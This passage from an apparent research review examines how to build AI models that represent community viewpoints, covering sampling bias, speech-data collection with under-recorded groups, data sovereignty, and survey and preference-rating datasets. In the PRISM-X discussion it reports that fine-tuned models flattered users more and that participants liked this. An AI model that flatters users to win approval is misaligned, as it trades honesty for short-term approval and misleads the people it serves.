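Even a community with a large corpus may be poorly represented if the members who post differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how this affects an average. If n of a population's N members are on record and f = n/N, then

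error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being on record and holding the opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The square root measures how much of the population is missing, and σ, the standard deviation of the opinion, measures how much people differ. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be on record.

Suppose a community has 10 million members, 100,000 of them post, and half of all members support some proposal. Then f is 0.01, the square root is 9.95 and σ is 0.5. With a correlation of only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.05, so the posts would suggest 55% support. A small difference in posting rates is enough to produce this error, such as 1.1% among supporters and 0.9% among opponents.

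A random sample of 100,000 people would normally be within 0.3 percentage points of the truth. To find how large a random sample would have the same typical error as the posts, Meng derives an upper limit,

n_eff = f / ((1 − f)ρ²),

which here is 0.0101/0.0001, or about 101 people. Doubling the number of posters raises this to 204 if the correlation stays the same, while halving the correlation raises it to 404. It is therefore much better to record a more typical set of members than to record more of the same kind.

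Correlations in real surveys have been large enough to matter. From a survey on the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people whom the pollsters had matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The bias remained, and the effective sample was between 12 and 22 people in every state, including Texas, where 4,222 had taken part.

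Matching or reweighting people by their traits works only as far as those traits explain who speaks up. Suppose half of a community is under 40, and a proposal has the support of 80% of the younger half and 40% of the older half, so total support is 60%. If the younger half writes 90% of the posts, and the posters in each age group are typical of that group, support measured from the posts is 76%. Giving each age group half the weight brings the estimate back to 60%.

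Now suppose that older people who post differ from other older people, and that 60% of those who post support the proposal. Support in the posts is then 78%, and reweighting by age lowers the figure to 70%, which removes less than half of the error. Reweighting uses the views of older posters to stand in for those of older members who never post, and nothing in the corpus shows how wrong that is.

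The correction also needs each poster's age, which Reddit doesn't ask for. A simpler correction needs only account names: a team can give every person equal weight, instead of every comment. The most active 20% of Reddit commenters wrote 84% of the comments, so a comment by anyone else would then count, on average, about 21 times as much as one by a heavy user. Repeating comments 21 times would be more repetition than Sedova and colleagues found useful, so it would be safer to cap the number of comments from each person and accept a smaller corpus. The cap keeps a few prolific members from defining the community, but it can't represent people who never comment.

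Chooi removed much of the remaining bias by estimating the correlation ρ from the 2016 election and subtracting its expected effect in 2024. This reduced the typical error in Trump's vote share from 0.13 to 0.05, but it required knowing the true result of an earlier election. Few communities have anything comparable, so a team usually can't calculate ρ for its own corpus, and so it can't make this correction.

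Meng's identity is also only a partial guide to community models, because it describes averages and a fine-tuned model's output isn't simply the average of its training posts. The identity also assumes that what people put on record is what they think, as Meng points out. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the framework leaves out every source of survey error other than sampling bias. On a forum, where people joke, exaggerate and play to the audience, those other errors could easily be as large as sampling bias.

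### Which correction fits which gap

| Gap | Correction | What it requires | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large corpora differ in size | Cutting the larger one | A smaller corpus with plenty of text | A small community's own model, which is no better |
| A small corpus has little influence on a shared model | Drawing on it more often, perhaps up to 15 to 20 times | Mostly correct attribution | Subjects that members never wrote about |
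| Included communities count in the wrong proportions | New weights wᵢ | Population shares from an outside source | Groups without a model |
| A few members wrote most of the text | A limit on posts per person | Account names | Members who never post |
| Some kinds of members post less than others | Reweighting by age, region or similar traits | Those traits for both posters and the whole community | Differences between posters and similar people who don't post |
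| A group has no corpus | None of these | New text, or another record of the group's views | The whole gap |

The last row follows from the sampling rule, since a corpus with n_i = 0 has a probability of zero for every positive exponent. A group with a little text is better off, but it too gains more from new text than from any adjustment. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating 5,000 posts can be worth at most 80,000 fresh posts, and adding a second set of 5,000 would raise that limit to 160,000.

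## Collecting new speech and writing with under-recorded groups

When a group has left too little text, a team can ask its members for more. Several recent projects have done this by recording speech, so people can contribute even if they never write their language or post online. These projects were meant mainly to improve speech recognition, not to train community models, but their methods and budgets give a fair idea of what a corpus for an under-recorded group would take. A much smaller project in Bangladesh asked people for their views, which the large speech projects mostly did not.

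### Recording 18 African languages

African Next Voices has recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Three of its leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), name the Gates Foundation as the main funder and Meta as another. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates grant at $2.2 million.

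The Kenyan part contains about 3,000 hours of speech from roughly 4,700 people. Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) explain in *AfriVoices-KE* that they chose five languages (Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali) to represent the country's main language families and reach as many speakers as possible. This approach is closer to starting from a population frame than any used for the partisan corpora. Still, Kenya has over 60 languages, and more than 50 of them have no public digital resources.

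The wider project also favours large groups, because it aims to cover up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages. Smaller languages depend on other efforts, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports that more than 170 language communities recently joined Common Voice, bringing the total to well over 300 languages.

In Kenya, local organisers, often respected figures in their communities, invited people to record themselves with a phone app. Contributors read sentences aloud, answered questions or described pictures. They earned about $16 for each hour of speech that passed review, and transcribers earned $38, presumably also per hour of speech. Many people were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions. The app also ran badly on older, cheaper phones, which excluded some people who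 wanted to take part.

The team set quotas for sex and age but did not meet all of them. Among contributors whose age was recorded, 65% were under 30 and 9% were over 40. About 64% of all contributors had been to college or university, and 3% had only been to primary school. Recording on a smartphone probably favoured the young and educated, much as posting online does.

The South African part also comes mostly from young people. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes about 3,000 hours of speech from some 2,350 speakers of seven languages. Two thirds of the clips came from people under 30, and fewer than one in 250 came from people aged 60 or over. Three of the languages have no clips from that older group.

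These recordings have clearly helped machines to recognise the languages. Marivate and colleagues tested Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, before and after fine-tuning it on their data. They measured the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words in the correct transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted. The rate fell from 223% to 13% for Setswana and from 190% to 12% for Xitsonga. (It can exceed 100% because Whisper sometimes produces words that nobody said.)

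A few hundred hours of speech per language were enough for large gains. In a separate test, the error rate for isiXhosa fell from 40% after training on 50 hours to 24% after 250 hours. For Tshivenda, the error rate stopped falling at about 150 hours.

### From hours to words

CommunityLM used 100 million words to train each party's model. Matching that with recorded speech would take about 11,000 hours, at 150 words a minute or 9,000 an hour.

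At the Kenyan rates, paying speakers and transcribers for 11,000 hours would cost about $600,000, not counting reviewers, organisers, software and travel. The Gates grant works out to $244 for each of the 9,000 hours, and at that rate 11,000 hours would cost about $2.7 million. Even that figure may be too low, since the grant was not the only funding and the Kenyan team has not transcribed all of its recordings.

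*WAXAL* (2026) describes recordings of 5,021 people talking about pictures in 19 African languages. About 1,250 hours have transcripts, according to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, and a further 11,760 hours do not.

In the United States, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., recorded African American English for Project Elevate Black Voices. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that more than 530 people in 32 states answered questions over three weeks and were paid up to $599 each. If everyone received the maximum, paying speakers cost about $530 per hour of speech, over 30 times the Kenyan rate.

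| Project | People | Hours | Words at 150 a minute | Words for one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | About 4,700 | 3,005 | 27 million | 6.8 million (Kikuyu, the largest) |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | About 2,350 | 3,016 | 27 million | 4.5 million (isiXhosa, the largest) |
| *WAXAL* | 5,021 | About 13,000 | 117 million | 6 million (average) |
| Project Elevate Black Voices | Over 530 | 600 | 5.4 million | 5.4 million |

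*WAXAL* is the only one of these with as many words in total as one of CommunityLM's corpora, but its words are spread over 19 languages and people have transcribed only about a tenth of the recorded hours. Kikuyu, which has over eight million speakers, would have about 7% as many words as each party's model had. These figures are rough because 150 words a minute is a rate for English. One isiZulu word can express what takes several words in English, so isiZulu speakers need fewer.

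Nobody has shown that a community model needs 100 million words. Better speech recognition could also make further text cheaper by letting a community transcribe its radio programmes and public meetings automatically. At a 13% error rate, about one word in eight would still be wrong, and some errors could reverse a speaker's meaning.

### Language ability and range of views

A model that handles a group's language does not necessarily express its members' views. It could write perfect Maasai while giving the opinions of an average American Reddit user. The speech projects mainly improve language ability, which requires varied vocabulary, accents and grammar. A community model also needs to learn what members think and where they disagree.

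Sentences read aloud don't show the reader's opinions, because somebody else wrote them. The South African sentences came from sources including a farming magazine, a government newspaper, Wikipedia and translated manuals for goat keepers. Read sentences also don't prepare a speech recogniser very well for ordinary speech. When Marivate and colleagues trained Whisper on an older corpus of read sentences, its error rate was 14% on similar sentences but 71% on their own recordings.

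Spontaneous speech is better, but what people talk about depends on the prompts. The South African team taught its prompt writers to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" because asking why gets people talking. The answers will contain reasons, but they are unlikely to show what a community disagrees about. Civic life accounts for about 33 of 1,000 hours in the three languages for which the team lists it as a separate topic.

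The Kenyan project set aside 40% of its recordings for farming and food. Farmers disagree about land and water, so these recordings must contain some opinions. But the app limited each answer to 90 seconds, or about 225 words. In South Africa, a typical spontaneous clip had between 33 and 75 words, depending on the language, which rarely leaves room to state an opinion and also give reasons for it.

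The recordings also contain too few answers to each question to show how opinion varies among millions of people. Kenyan contributors chose from 4,727 written prompts and 5,469 pictures. The 2,336 hours of spontaneous speech, in clips of about 55 seconds, amount to roughly 153,000 clips, or about three for each prompt or picture in each language.

Rules that protect speakers also remove opinions, because people's views on religion, family and politics are often personal. The South African team told people to avoid sharing personal content, and the Kenyan team's advisers considered health taboos when they wrote the prompts. These precautions make sense for recordings that anyone may download.

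Project Elevate Black Voices used prompts such as "What are your hobbies?" to get people to speak naturally. Howard University says natural African American English is scarce in existing speech data because many Black users change how they talk when they address a device, so the team could not simply rely on recordings from products already in use. Washingtonian cites a 2020 study in which leading speech recognisers made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, with gaps of 12% for Google and 22% for Apple. The university's announcement gives no figures for how much the new recordings reduce such gaps.

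Collecting text for the views it expresses doesn't guarantee a range of views. Stanford PACS's *AAVE A Collection of AAVE* (2023) describes a text collection intended to capture "the diversity of Black thought". Most of the speeches in its leadership section are by Barack Obama, so a model trained on those speeches would mainly learn his opinions.

Longer interviews are closer to the data a community model needs. The Corpus of Regional African American Language has recordings of more than 150 interviews from several American cities, according to *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024). In *Meeting Two Worlds*, Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) point to oral history archives, where people tell their stories in their own words. One at the University of Florida is devoted to African American history. But people who agreed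 to speak to a linguist or historian did not necessarily agree to help train a model that represents their community.

### Asking for views in Bangladesh

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied why certain posts hurt members of Bangladesh's largest religious minority, Hindus, and its largest Indigenous ethnic minority, the Chakma. They worked with 11 people from each community for a month in late 2024, using a secret Facebook group and a secret WhatsApp group. Every week they asked for posts that participants found insensitive but that the majority tended to dismiss as harmless. Participants explained their objections, citing scripture, human rights documents or their own experience, and responded to one another. The researchers asked follow-up questions.

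The result was 132 examples with explanations, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group. The researchers split the text into 512-character pieces to suit the length of the entries, which suggests a total of perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 words. People say that much in an hour or two, but these examples contain far more argument than two hours of picture descriptions would.

In one post, a member of the Muslim majority mocked people who guard Hindu temples and offered to help break the idols. Some participants cited scripture on the role of idols in Hindu ritual. Another pointed out that certain believers worship a formless God and need no image, and quoted the Hindu teacher Swami Vivekananda on why most people do need one. The corpus records disagreement among Hindus as well as between Hindus and Muslims.

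Such a corpus is much too small for the kind of fine-tuning CommunityLM used. Das and colleagues instead used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. Their system retrieved two passages at a time for GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

One test post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where most Chakma live, that they didn't realize how little they knew. Without the corpus, GPT-4 judged the post neither hurtful nor insensitive, but with the corpus it described the post as dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. An expert from the Indigenous community preferred the second answer. In another post, GPT-4 flagged an offensive term for ethnic minorities but missed a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women, both with and without the corpus.

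The evidence that retrieval improved the answers is thin. Only two experts, one from each community, checked the answers for accuracy, and each saw ten posts. A statistical test showed that the corpus changed GPT-4's answers (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵⁴), but not that it improved them. The researchers also tested the system on posts from the corpus, so the software could retrieve what a participant had written about the same post. It is therefore unclear how well the system would handle new posts.

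The corpus also contains little information about the Chakma language, because participants wrote in Bengali and English, and the researchers translated everything into Bengali, the majority's language. A model with this corpus could explain a Chakma objection but might not be able to write a sentence in Chakma. A model trained on the Kenyan recordings would have roughly the opposite problem with Maasai.

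### Prompts and speakers for a range of views

A corpus of a group's views needs questions on which members disagree, such as whether to donate a kidney, who should inherit land or what schools should teach. People should give reasons as well as answers. An interviewer could also ask what others in the community would object to, which may bring out views people hesitate to claim as their own. The questions should cover many subjects, because a corpus about a single topic, such as insensitive posts or seed oils, contains little about anything else.

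Many people should answer the same question. If a share q of a community holds some view, the chance of hearing it from at least one of n randomly chosen members is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 5% of a group's members hold a view, speaking with three members chosen at random gives a 14% chance of hearing it. Speaking with 11 gives a 43% chance, and speaking with about 60 gives a 95% chance. These figures assume that everyone speaks frankly, which members of a minority may not do with a stranger or in front of one another.

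Sixty people who each answered 100 questions for three minutes would produce 300 hours of speech, or 2.7 million words, half the size of the Howard recordings. At the Kenyan rates, speakers and transcribers would cost about $16,000, although trained interviewers and careful recruitment would probably add much more. So recording the main views of one community need not take 11,000 hours. It is less clear whether 2.7 million words are enough to fine-tune a good community model. If not, a system could still retrieve passages from the transcripts, as *Mod-Guide* does.

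Choosing the 60 people is harder than recording them. They should come from every group within the community that might think differently, and those groups vary from one community to another. Das and colleagues asked about caste, gender, age and where people grew up, because earlier research had found that experiences differed by these categories. Most of their Hindu participants came from disadvantaged castes, partly because most Hindus in Bangladesh do and partly because the researchers wanted to counter interpretations of Hinduism that favour the dominant castes. With only 11 people, the corpus can't show how common each view is.

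The Kenyan quotas would have helped here if the team had met them. Leaving out older people does limited damage to speech recognition as long as the recogniser still learns their vocabulary and pronunciation. It matters much more for a community model when it answers questions about subjects such as inheritance or religion, where older and younger people may disagree.

### Who controls the recordings

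Collecting new material has one clear ethical advantage over scraping old posts, because collectors can ask people for consent first. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most people whose writing trains large models are included without their consent, and often without their knowledge. The projects in Kenya, South Africa and Bangladesh all obtained informed consent. But consenting at the start doesn't give people control over what others do with their words later.

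Both African Next Voices datasets use the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse and adapt the material, even for profit, if they credit its creators. The Kenyan team asks users to fill in a request form and prohibits using the data for surveillance or exploitation. The South African team's ethical use statement rules out voice cloning. It isn't obvious how anyone would enforce these conditions once people have downloaded thousands of hours of recordings.

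A good argument for open access is that researchers in poorer countries often can't get restricted data, and a speaker of Tshivenda benefits if any company in the world can build a tool that works in Tshivenda. Marivate and colleagues chose an open licence for reasons like these. They also write that standard licences can undermine a community's ownership, and describe two alternatives. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere, who can be asked for more in return. The Esethu licence puts licensing income back into new data and local jobs.

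Howard University chose tighter control. It owns the recordings and decides who may use them. At first, only Google and historically Black colleges and universities had access, and the university planned to consider other applicants later. This protects participants from some misuse, but it gives an advantage to Google, which paid for the project. Other teams that wanted to build a community model from the recordings would have to wait.

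Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern how others collect, hold and use data about them. The authority belongs to the people as a whole, so the consent of individual speakers may not be enough. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, describes the history behind this principle. Outsiders have often taken Indigenous knowledge without the consent of the tribes and families it came from, and without paying or recognising them.

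Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that it is 92% accurate and did better than similar attempts by major technology companies. Te Hiku trained the recogniser on decades of archived radio and on clips it asked people to record. Radio archives probably contain a wider range of opinion than picture descriptions, since people go on the radio to discuss things.

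This independence was expensive. In slides for the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) lists $15 million in funding (possibly New Zealand dollars) and explains that Te Hiku had to build its own models because big technology companies saw no money in the language. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes a successor project, Papa Reo, which has seven years of government funding and is meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools.

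Te Hiku Media practises data sovereignty through its Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori word for guardianship. When people share recordings through its pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the data. It promises to use the recordings only in ways that fit Māori values and help to revive, preserve and promote the language. It calls the licence a "living license" and expects to revise it.

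Outsiders who want to use Te Hiku Media's software, *papareo api*, must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai (2024), it prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora. Under these terms, a research team could not use the speech recogniser to transcribe Māori radio for a community model. Te Hiku argues in the software's licence that simply opening access to its tools and data would let Māori people be "colonised digitally".

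### When a group refuses

The drawback of refusing is that a pluralistic system will still answer questions about the group, using whatever outsiders have written. For example, if Māori organisations refuse to supply a corpus, users who ask for a Māori view may get one assembled from tourist guides, old ethnographies and strangers' comments.

The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a group should agree to be modelled. Giving permission wouldn't remove the outsiders' text, and whether a group gains from having a model depends largely on who runs it. A more accurate model may be more dangerous if hostile people use it. Hindus and Indigenous people in Bangladesh have faced organised violence, and a model that convincingly imitates their writing could help someone impersonate them or predict their reactions. Te Hiku's restrictions on surveillance address a similar risk.

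Refusal also doesn't stop others from collecting what is already public, because an organisation can control its own archive and tools but not the rest of the web. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, a page by Te Hiku, refers readers to the organisation's criticism of OpenAI's Whisper as a case of colonisation.

It is also unclear who may refuse on a group's behalf. A broadcaster or tribal council can speak for a people in ways that individuals signing a company's consent form can't, but some members may want a model that their leaders reject. Young people, or those who live far from the community, may have the least influence over that decision even though they may have the most use for the tools. But an individual who agrees to contribute may reveal customs or family matters that also belong to others.

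A modular system allows a compromise in which a community keeps its corpus and model on its own computers, because the main model needs only a comment, mᵢ, from each community model. The community could also decline certain questions or switch its model off. The operator of the main system could still save the comments and train on them, so the community would need an agreement like Te Hiku's to prevent that.

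People can withdraw their words more easily from a retrieval system than from a fine-tuned model. Once an explanation is deleted from a collection like the one in *Mod-Guide*, the system can no longer retrieve it. Removing one person's words from a fine-tuned model generally requires training the model again. A team that promises people they can change their minds should choose its method with this difference in mind.

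If a group refuses to take part, an answer about that group should include that fact. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* objects to treating non-response as mere missing data, because people may have declined for a reason. A note that the community has chosen not to provide a model would be more informative to the user than a confident paragraph based on other people's descriptions.

### A say over the categories

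Even people who gladly supply data may have no say over what happens to it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* distinguishes supplying data from procedural standing, the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system. Those decisions include which categories the system uses. If developers have already fixed the categories, participants can only supply examples for them.

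The article illustrates this with a project on images of inclusive public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety, comfort and accessibility. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the developers turned the comparisons into training data by majority vote. People preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's, but they often judged two images to be equal. A tie might mean both images were good, neither showed enough, or the answer depended on who was using the space. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected images loses these differences.

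The speech projects made similar choices before most contributors arrived. In Kenya, the team set aside 40% of the recordings for farming and food because they expected farming tools to be an important use. Local people helped write the list of prompts, but a contributor who cared more about land rights or policing could only choose from that list. Participants in Bangladesh had more control because they decided which posts were insensitive and why, but the researchers had already decided that the corpus would be about insensitive speech.

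*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech technology, concludes that community consent and participation in governance remain underdeveloped. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) cites Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, as an example of treating speakers as experts rather than data sources.

Somebody still has to make decisions, and taking part in all of them would be a burden, especially for unpaid participants. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* accepts that every system has to simplify, but asks developers to explain their categories, record dissent and give the people affected a way to get the categories changed. For important decisions, this could include the right to stop a release. The article offers no evidence yet that these procedures lead to better systems, and acknowledges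 that they take money and time.

A team building a pool of community models should first decide who counts as one community. Hindus from disadvantaged castes in Bangladesh might not want to share a model with Hindus from dominant castes, and the Chakma might object to a single model for all Indigenous peoples of the hills. The team should ask about this before it records anyone, because it can't divide a corpus by caste or region later if it didn't note each person's caste and region. The answers also affect how many people the team needs. If one community turns out to be four, the team would need about 240 people instead of 60, and 1,200 hours of speech instead of 300, to hear the views that 5% of each group hold.

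## Surveys and preference ratings as an alternative to posted text

Long recorded interviews would provide rich material for a community model, but few teams could afford them for hundreds of groups. Surveys require much less from each person, so they can cover a whole population. They also let builders choose the communities first, whereas the builders of most existing pools started with text.

### Listing the population first

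A survey team starts with a population frame, such as all the adults in a country, divided by region, age and religion. It then decides how many people to ask in each group. Someone who has never posted online can have the same chance of selection as someone who posts every day. If some people refuse, the results can still be biased in the way Meng's identity describes, but the team can at least use the frame to see which kinds of people are missing, which it couldn't learn from a corpus.

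The team also has to report the groups separately. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example in which two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts the reverse. The model's average of 0.5 is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early project of this kind. It collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most of Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States are in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran separate studies in 33 countries, with quotas that gave each world region similar numbers. For Britain and the United States they recruited 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, so those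 two countries supplied about 40% of the participants.

Participants were asked for two conversations on any subject of their choice, two on something important to them, and two on something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Paying participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes each cost about £16,000 in total, not much more than 300 hours of transcribed speech would cost at the Kenyan rates.

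The ratings can favor different models depending on whom researchers ask. Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if a sample of Americans picked one model for everybody. Compared with a representative sample of 100, a sample of 100 white people tended to pick a model that the whole population liked slightly better on average but that non-white people liked less. No model suited a majority, and the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others.

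### Turning ratings into training data

Developers usually convert ratings into preference pairs, each with a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ(β [log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the original. If β is 0.1, the penalty starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.49 when the preferred answer is ten times as probable as it was originally and the rejected answer is a tenth as probable. With enough pairs from one community, a team could train a model for that community without using any forum posts.

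Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to judge models trained on the ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one small model on everyone's preference pairs together. They trained a second the same way, but it also learned a short numerical code for each person. Participants preferred both to the original model and to a version given a written description of the participant. But the personal codes added very little to the improvement from the pooled ratings.

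This is discouraging for anyone hoping to build distinct community models from ratings. One possible reason is the small amount of data per person, since the median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons. Another is that people reward some of the same things whatever their views. The fine-tuned models wrote more, flattered users more and did more to form a relationship with them, and participants liked this, at least in a short test. A third is that participants rarely had very different answers to choose from.

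### Preferences for answers that nobody offered

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated this third possibility in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In one of their examples, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious participant can only choose the best of those, so the resulting pair contains no information about faith. DPO can then make the model warmer or briefer, but it can't teach the model the religious preference.

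To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. In most cases, the four answers varied along one of two scales from research on global values. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests freely. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that were, on average, secular and self-expressive, while only 41% of people's scores fell in the same range.

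That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. One of the four answers was always the standard answer from Llama 3.3, an open model by Meta, and the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose it. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The standard answer evidently suits many people fairly well, though less so in India.

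When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one of them expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and survival values in 30%. When the researchers instead asked a model to write all four at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn a preference from such answers. Using PRISM's questions, they had GPT-4o choose the candidate answer that best expressed a given value, trained models on those choices, and had GPT-4o compare the fine-tuned models with the originals. When the candidates were independent, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned models only about half the time, even with PRISM's original answers from 21 models. When the candidates were deliberately varied, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned models about 70% to 90% of the time. So the choice of candidates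 limits what models can learn from training. But GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, so the test doesn't show that people who hold those values would be happier with the fine-tuned models.

The researchers used varied candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant had 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 shared questions, so the dataset can be used to study how opinion divides on the same question.

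In the survey, people's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the overall pattern was much the same in all of them. Organising pools by country, with a model for each, would therefore miss most of the disagreement about everyday requests. Countries might differ more on abortion or national pride, which the survey's requests avoided.

Varied candidates also help only if the model can produce the missing view. Any large model can write a religious message of condolence, but it may be unable to write what a Chakma elder would say. In that case, community members can supply the answer themselves. In a smaller study before the main survey, about 200 people in each country could write their own answer if none of the options suited them.

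### Training on survey results

Polling organisations already hold decades of answers from groups that never built a forum. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, turned some of these into a dataset called SubPOP. For training, it has 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's American surveys, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as income, race and ideology. The model reads a question together with a description of a group, such as people who live in the South, and gives each answer option a probability. Training reduces

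Σ p(answer) log [p(answer) / q(answer)],

where p is the share of the group that chose an answer and q is the model's probability for it. If a group split 60–40 and the model predicted 80–20, the penalty would be 0.6 ln 0.75 + 0.4 ln 2, or about 0.10. A perfect match has no penalty.

The researchers tested four models on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured error using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the prediction into the real result. A lower distance means a more accurate prediction.

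| Method | Distance, Pew questions | Distance, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt for each of the four models | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| A fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The pool of partisan community models was worse at matching the spread of answers than giving every answer the same probability. It was better at identifying a group's most common answer, with an error rate of 56% on the Pew questions compared with 73% for a plain prompt. Suh and colleagues attribute the poor match partly to the overconfidence of main models tuned to follow instructions, so the choice of communities may not be the cause. SubPOP also trains on the same kind of question as the test. Even so, survey answers look like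 much better training data than posts for matching how views are spread.

The fine-tuned model also did well on groups missing from its training data. Training closed 47% of the gap between a plain prompt and the best achievable score for the original 22 groups, and 45% for four age groups left out of training. This is limited evidence that the method would work for under-recorded groups, because everyone over 65 also has an income, a race and an ideology, so their answers were already part of other groups' results. A small religious minority with unusual views would be a harder test.

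In a system like *Modular Pluralism*, a model trained on surveys could predict each group's answer probabilities dᵢ without any comments. The population frame could supply the weights wᵢ for groups that don't overlap.

### How few answers a new group needs

A group outside the big surveys may still be able to answer a short questionnaire. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a small add-on network to predict a group's answers from a few examples. During training, the network is given some of a group's answers and predicts the rest, for one group after another. It learns which answers tend to go together and can apply this to a new group without further training.

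With results for 15 or 20 questions, the method matched new American groups 7.1% better than the next best method, and new countries 8.4% better. Fewer than ten questions were enough to improve the match for Nigeria, which benefited least from the partisan pool. But each example is the result of a poll, so ten examples could mean ten questions put to a thousand Nigerians. The network also needs other groups to learn from, and will probably do worse on a group whose combination of opinions is unlike any of theirs. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea to individuals, inferring what one user wants from a handful of choices between answers.

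Written feedback can also go a long way. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, ran a model on 50 questions, once with a comment from a given perspective and once without. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity,

s = (1/50) Σ [h(question with comment) − h(question)],

and added s to that activity when the model answered new questions. This steers the model toward the perspective without changing its parameters. On the international polls in GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance for one model fell from 0.345 to 0.291. Supplying comments on every question reduced it to 0.245, so more feedback was still better.

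Luo and colleagues generated the comments in that test as in *Modular Pluralism*, using community models that each had their own corpus, rather than collecting them from people. Fifty comments from members of an unrecorded group might work as well, but nobody has shown that they do.

Their results also show that a low distance alone is weak evidence that a model has learned what a group thinks. Another model, Gemma 2, had almost the same distance with steering (0.289) as with three examples in the prompt (0.290), but its score for naming a country's most common answer was 42 out of 100 with steering and 1 out of 100 with the examples.

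### Finding a missing viewpoint without a corpus

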